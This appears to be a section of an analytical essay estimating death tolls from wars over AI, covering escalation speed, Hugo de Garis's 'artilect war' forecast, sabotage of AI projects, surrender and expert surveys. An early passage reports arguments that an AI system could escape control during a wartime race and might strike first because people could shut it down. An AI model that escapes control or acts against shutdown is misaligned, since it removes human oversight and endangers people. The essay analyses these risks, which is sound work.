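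New weapons don't always kill more people. As American missiles became more accurate, they could use smaller warheads, and the total explosive power of the American nuclear arsenal fell by almost nine-tenths between 1960 and the mid-1990s. AI could improve accuracy further, but this might tempt leaders to use the weapons more often.

Haste could turn a small war into a large one. In 1962 President Kennedy had almost two weeks to resolve the Cuban missile crisis, and several of his advisers wanted to start with air strikes. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne's argument that an AI that assumed its opponents were rational might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. They add that the superpowers spent decades developing procedures to manage the risk of nuclear war, and that nothing comparable exists for AI more advanced than people. If both sides' machines reacted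 within seconds, a limited strike could escalate before either leader knew about it. Governments can reduce this danger by building in delays, but a side that expects to lose from waiting will be reluctant to add them.

A government at war might also use AI systems that it would not trust in peacetime. A reader commenting on the forum essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict* argued that an AI might stay under control only while its operators limited its power. Each side would then accept a little more risk to keep up with the other, until one of the systems escaped. Rendall and colleagues point out that such an AI could kill people without hating them, by taking resources they need to survive. They also say that people and the AI could each have a reason to strike first, because people might shut the AI down.

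If wartime haste raised the chance of an AI killing everyone by 1 percentage point, the expected deaths would be about 82 million, more than twice the number who die in the opening hours of Princeton's simulated nuclear war. Only the increase counts towards the war's toll, because a peacetime AI race carries the same danger. A war that destroyed data centres and chip factories might slow AI development and reduce that danger.

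### De Garis's prediction of billions of deaths

Hugo de Garis (1989), in *What If AI Succeeds?*, expected 21st-century politics to revolve around whether people or machines should be the dominant species. In another paper he wrote that year, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he foresaw a conflict on a "planetary and military scale" but did not say how many people would die. By 2001, when he drafted *The Artilect War* (published as a book in 2005), he was predicting billions of deaths.

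Hugo de Garis used the word "artilect" for a godlike artificial intellect. He called the people who want to build artilects Cosmists and the people who oppose them Terrans. In an interview for Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he rejected the idea of a war between humans and machines, arguing that people would become alarmed before the machines got that smart. In his scenario, saboteurs and assassins attack AI companies first. The Terrans then decide to kill the Cosmists before an artilect is finished, because it would be impossible to defeat. The Cosmists see this coming and arm themselves.

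In a 2008 conference paper also called *The Artilect War*, de Garis estimated his death toll by extending a graph. He put deaths at 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, and projected billions for a war in the late 21st century.

He gave no formula, but we can reconstruct one. Deaths rose 50 to 100 times in the 130 years between 1815 and 1945. If they kept multiplying at the same rate for another 145 years, a major war in 2090 would kill between about 4 and 17 billion people. The higher figure is more than the number of people likely to be alive then. If deaths instead rose by the same number each year, the war would kill between 105 and 210 million. The estimate in the billions therefore depends on assuming that deaths multiply, and three wars are too few to test that assumption.

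The steady rise also depends on his choice of three wars. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed some 20 to 30 million people in the mid-19th century, about as many as his figure for the First World War, and including it would break the pattern. No war in the 80 years since the Second World War has killed nearly as many people as that war did. Clauset's statistics suggest that very large wars occur irregularly, without a clear upward trend in size.

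De Garis thought public opinion would make the war especially bitter. He used to end his talks by asking whether humanity should build artilects, or godlike machines, "despite the risk that they might decide" to wipe it out. He had expected about 10 per cent of the audience to say yes, but usually 40 to 60 per cent did. His audiences weren't typical voters, though, and someone who is willing to take a risk with AI isn't necessarily willing to kill for it.

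De Garis's scenario doesn't depend on an even split. In the 2001 draft, he expected most people to become Terrans and probably every country to ban artilects. The remaining Cosmists would hide in an asteroid colony of perhaps a few hundred people and threaten the Earth with self-replicating machines or an engineered plague. The billions of deaths then depend on a small group having a weapon that can kill most of humanity. That is conceivable, but it is a prediction about weapons and has little connection to the graph or the votes. De Garis himself called the later parts of the scenario speculation.

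Some of his critics thought people could avoid the conflict by adding artificial parts to their brains and becoming artilects themselves. He replied that this would work only if everyone changed at the same pace, and that Terrans would hate the altered people as much as the machines. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also hopes humanity will create artilects, is more optimistic that their rise will be peaceful.

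De Garis also conceded that the dispute would become irrelevant if machines improved themselves within seconds of reaching human level. The war he predicted requires progress slow enough for two mass movements to form, arm and learn to hate each other. If AI advances as quickly as many people in the industry now expect, governments are more likely to fight over it than movements are. His argument about striking before it is too late still applies to governments, but it concerns why a war might start, not how many people it would kill.

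### Attacking machines instead of people

An attacker can stop an AI project without killing large numbers of people, by corrupting a training run, cutting the power or destroying chips in a building with a small night staff. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* suggests that an AI could choose its targets precisely, so leaders might be less reluctant to use it than a nuclear weapon. Rivals might secretly sabotage each other in small ways for years, slowing each other's economies without provoking open war.

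Past cyberattacks give this some support. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which the United States and Britain blamed on Russia, targeted Ukraine but spread to companies around the world. It did about $10 billion in damage by an American estimate, and nobody has confirmed a death from it. An attack on a power grid could do more harm. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to a winter storm in February 2021, during which millions of homes lost power for days. At the same rate, nearly 3,000 people would die across the entire United States, which would be catastrophic for a cyberattack but a small number for a war.

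A much longer failure could be far worse. Ben Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for the Marine Corps University Press, imagines an American and a Chinese AGI that are forbidden to harm people directly. In May 2030 they destroy each other and almost all advanced technology within hours, returning humanity to seventeenth-century conditions. Zweibelson gives no death toll, but the seventeenth-century world fed well under a billion people, so most of today's 8 billion would probably starve.

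The fictional scenario assumes that two machines could disable nearly everything at once and that nobody could repair any of it. Real countries have spare parts, printed manuals and equipment that isn't connected to a network. But the scenario shows why a rule against harming people directly gives limited protection, because the number of people who die after an attack on machines depends mostly on what those machines were doing and how long they stay broken.

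Robots could also do more of the fighting. If armies consisted entirely of machines, a battle might kill hardly anyone. The war in Ukraine suggests this won't happen soon, because both sides use drones on a huge scale and it was still the deadliest war of 2025. Both armies still need soldiers to hold ground, and drones are good at killing them. A government fighting for survival might also send people to fight if it ran out of machines, rather than surrender.

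Theft can replace an attack, and players in the exercises chose it readily. This probably saves lives in the short term. But it also gives more parties a powerful system, and if the rivals fight later, they will be more evenly matched, which could make the war longer.

*AI and the Probability of Conflict* points out that leaders may be more willing to start fighting if they think it will stay in cyberspace and kill few people.

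### Yielding without a fight

A state with an overwhelming lead in AI might not need to attack anyone. If its rivals could see that they would lose, they could accept its terms and avoid a war. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* concludes that a lead gained quickly enough would probably eliminate the possibility of war, though this depends on rivals being unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

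Weaker states don't always yield, even when defeat looks certain to outsiders. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait before the Gulf War, despite the American technological lead that Aschenbrenner stressed. Saddam Hussein seems to have doubted that the Americans would accept the losses of a ground war. A lead in AI, which is harder to see than a fleet of aircraft, might be even less convincing.

Surrender doesn't guarantee safety either. Czechoslovakia's president, Emil Hácha, gave in to Germany in March 1939 after Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague, and there was hardly any fighting. During the occupation, the Germans murdered nearly 80,000 Jews from the Czech lands. UCDP counts such killings as one-sided violence, separately from battle deaths. One-sided violence killed about 76,500 people in 2025, over five times as many as in 2024. Uppsala University attributes much of the rise to massacres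 in the Sudanese city of El Fasher after paramilitary forces captured it.

A conqueror with AI might have less need to kill, because it could watch everyone and prevent revolts. People could then live for generations under a government they hated and had no prospect of removing. Anyone who judged the conquest only by its death toll would consider it a success. Ukraine has kept fighting since 2022 despite an enormous loss of life, which suggests how much many people will give up to avoid foreign rule.

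The outcome would depend on what the winner wanted. A leader who demanded only that rivals stop building superintelligence would take much less from them than one who demanded their territory. But *AI and the Probability of Conflict* notes that states and groups with unchecked power have rarely been benign. A peaceful surrender that led to oppressive rule could be worse than a limited war that left both countries independent, though it would still be better than a nuclear war.

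### Whether sabotage would prevent large wars or start them

Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments become willing to sabotage each other's AI projects, and that this creates a 1 per cent chance each year of limited strikes that kill 1,000 people. The strikes would add 10 expected deaths a year, very few compared with the 244,600 deaths in 2025.

If one in ten of these strikes escalates to a war that kills 50 million people, escalation adds 50,000 expected deaths a year (1 per cent of one-tenth of 50 million). But sabotage may also prevent wars, for example by making a rival's dominance less likely and so giving a frightened state an alternative to all-out attack. If sabotage lowers the yearly chance of the same war from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent, it prevents 50,000 expected deaths a year. The table shows how the balance changes with the share of strikes that escalate.

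| Strikes that escalate | Expected deaths added each year | Expected deaths prevented each year | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10,010 | 50,000 | 39,990 fewer |
| 10% | 50,010 | 50,000 | 10 more |
| 20% | 100,010 | 50,000 | 50,010 more |

Sabotage saves lives, roughly, if it prevents more large wars than it starts. The number of people a large war kills barely affects this, provided the wars started and the wars prevented are equally deadly. If a large war killed 5 million people instead of 50 million, the deaths from escalation and the deaths prevented would both shrink to a tenth, and at an escalation rate of 10 per cent they would still cancel out. But if a war that grew out of sabotage killed 100 million people because it caught governments unprepared, the same escalation rate would add 100,000 deaths a year, twice the number prevented.

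There is little evidence for any of these rates. No large war followed the raids on Osirak and al-Kibar, but one did follow the 2025 strikes on Iran within nine months, and none of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. Nobody has tried to prevent a war by threatening to sabotage an AI project. Whether an attack would save lives overall probably depends on the method. Covert sabotage can delay a project while giving its owner a chance to avoid a public confrontation, so it could plausibly save lives. A missile attack on a nuclear power's data centres is much more likely to escalate, and would have to prevent a great many other wars to outweigh that risk.

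### What experts and forecasters expect

Few surveys cover both great-power war and AI. In a survey published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts on nuclear issues and 41 experienced forecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median forecaster said 1 per cent.

Spread evenly over 21 years, these answers come to about 0.24 per cent a year for the experts and 0.05 per cent for the forecasters. The 0.5 per cent in the example above is about twice the experts' figure and ten times the forecasters', though it concerns a larger war that need not be nuclear. The two groups disagree about the risk by about 0.2 percentage points a year, which is more than the 0.1-point reduction that the example assumes sabotage would bring.

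The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* found more pessimism. It surveyed 357 strategists and forecasting specialists about the next ten years. Forty per cent expected another world war by 2035, meaning a conflict between great powers on several fronts, and 65 per cent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force. These figures are the shares of respondents who expected each event, not estimates of its probability. If every respondent had put the chance of a world war at 45 per cent, all of them could have answered that they didn't expect one.

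*Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) came closer to asking about a war over AI. Of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers contacted, 75 replied. They were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and to judge how likely various explanations were. One explanation was a war that led to the catastrophe only because AI had made it worse. The respondents disagreed widely about which explanation was most likely, and their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

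Because the question assumed a catastrophe, the answers can't show how likely an AI-related war is, and they don't cover wars that kill thousands or millions. In a more useful survey, experts would separately estimate the chance that the United States and China fight over AI by a given year and the number of deaths if they do. The same experts would then make the same estimates for a war between the two countries over anything else.
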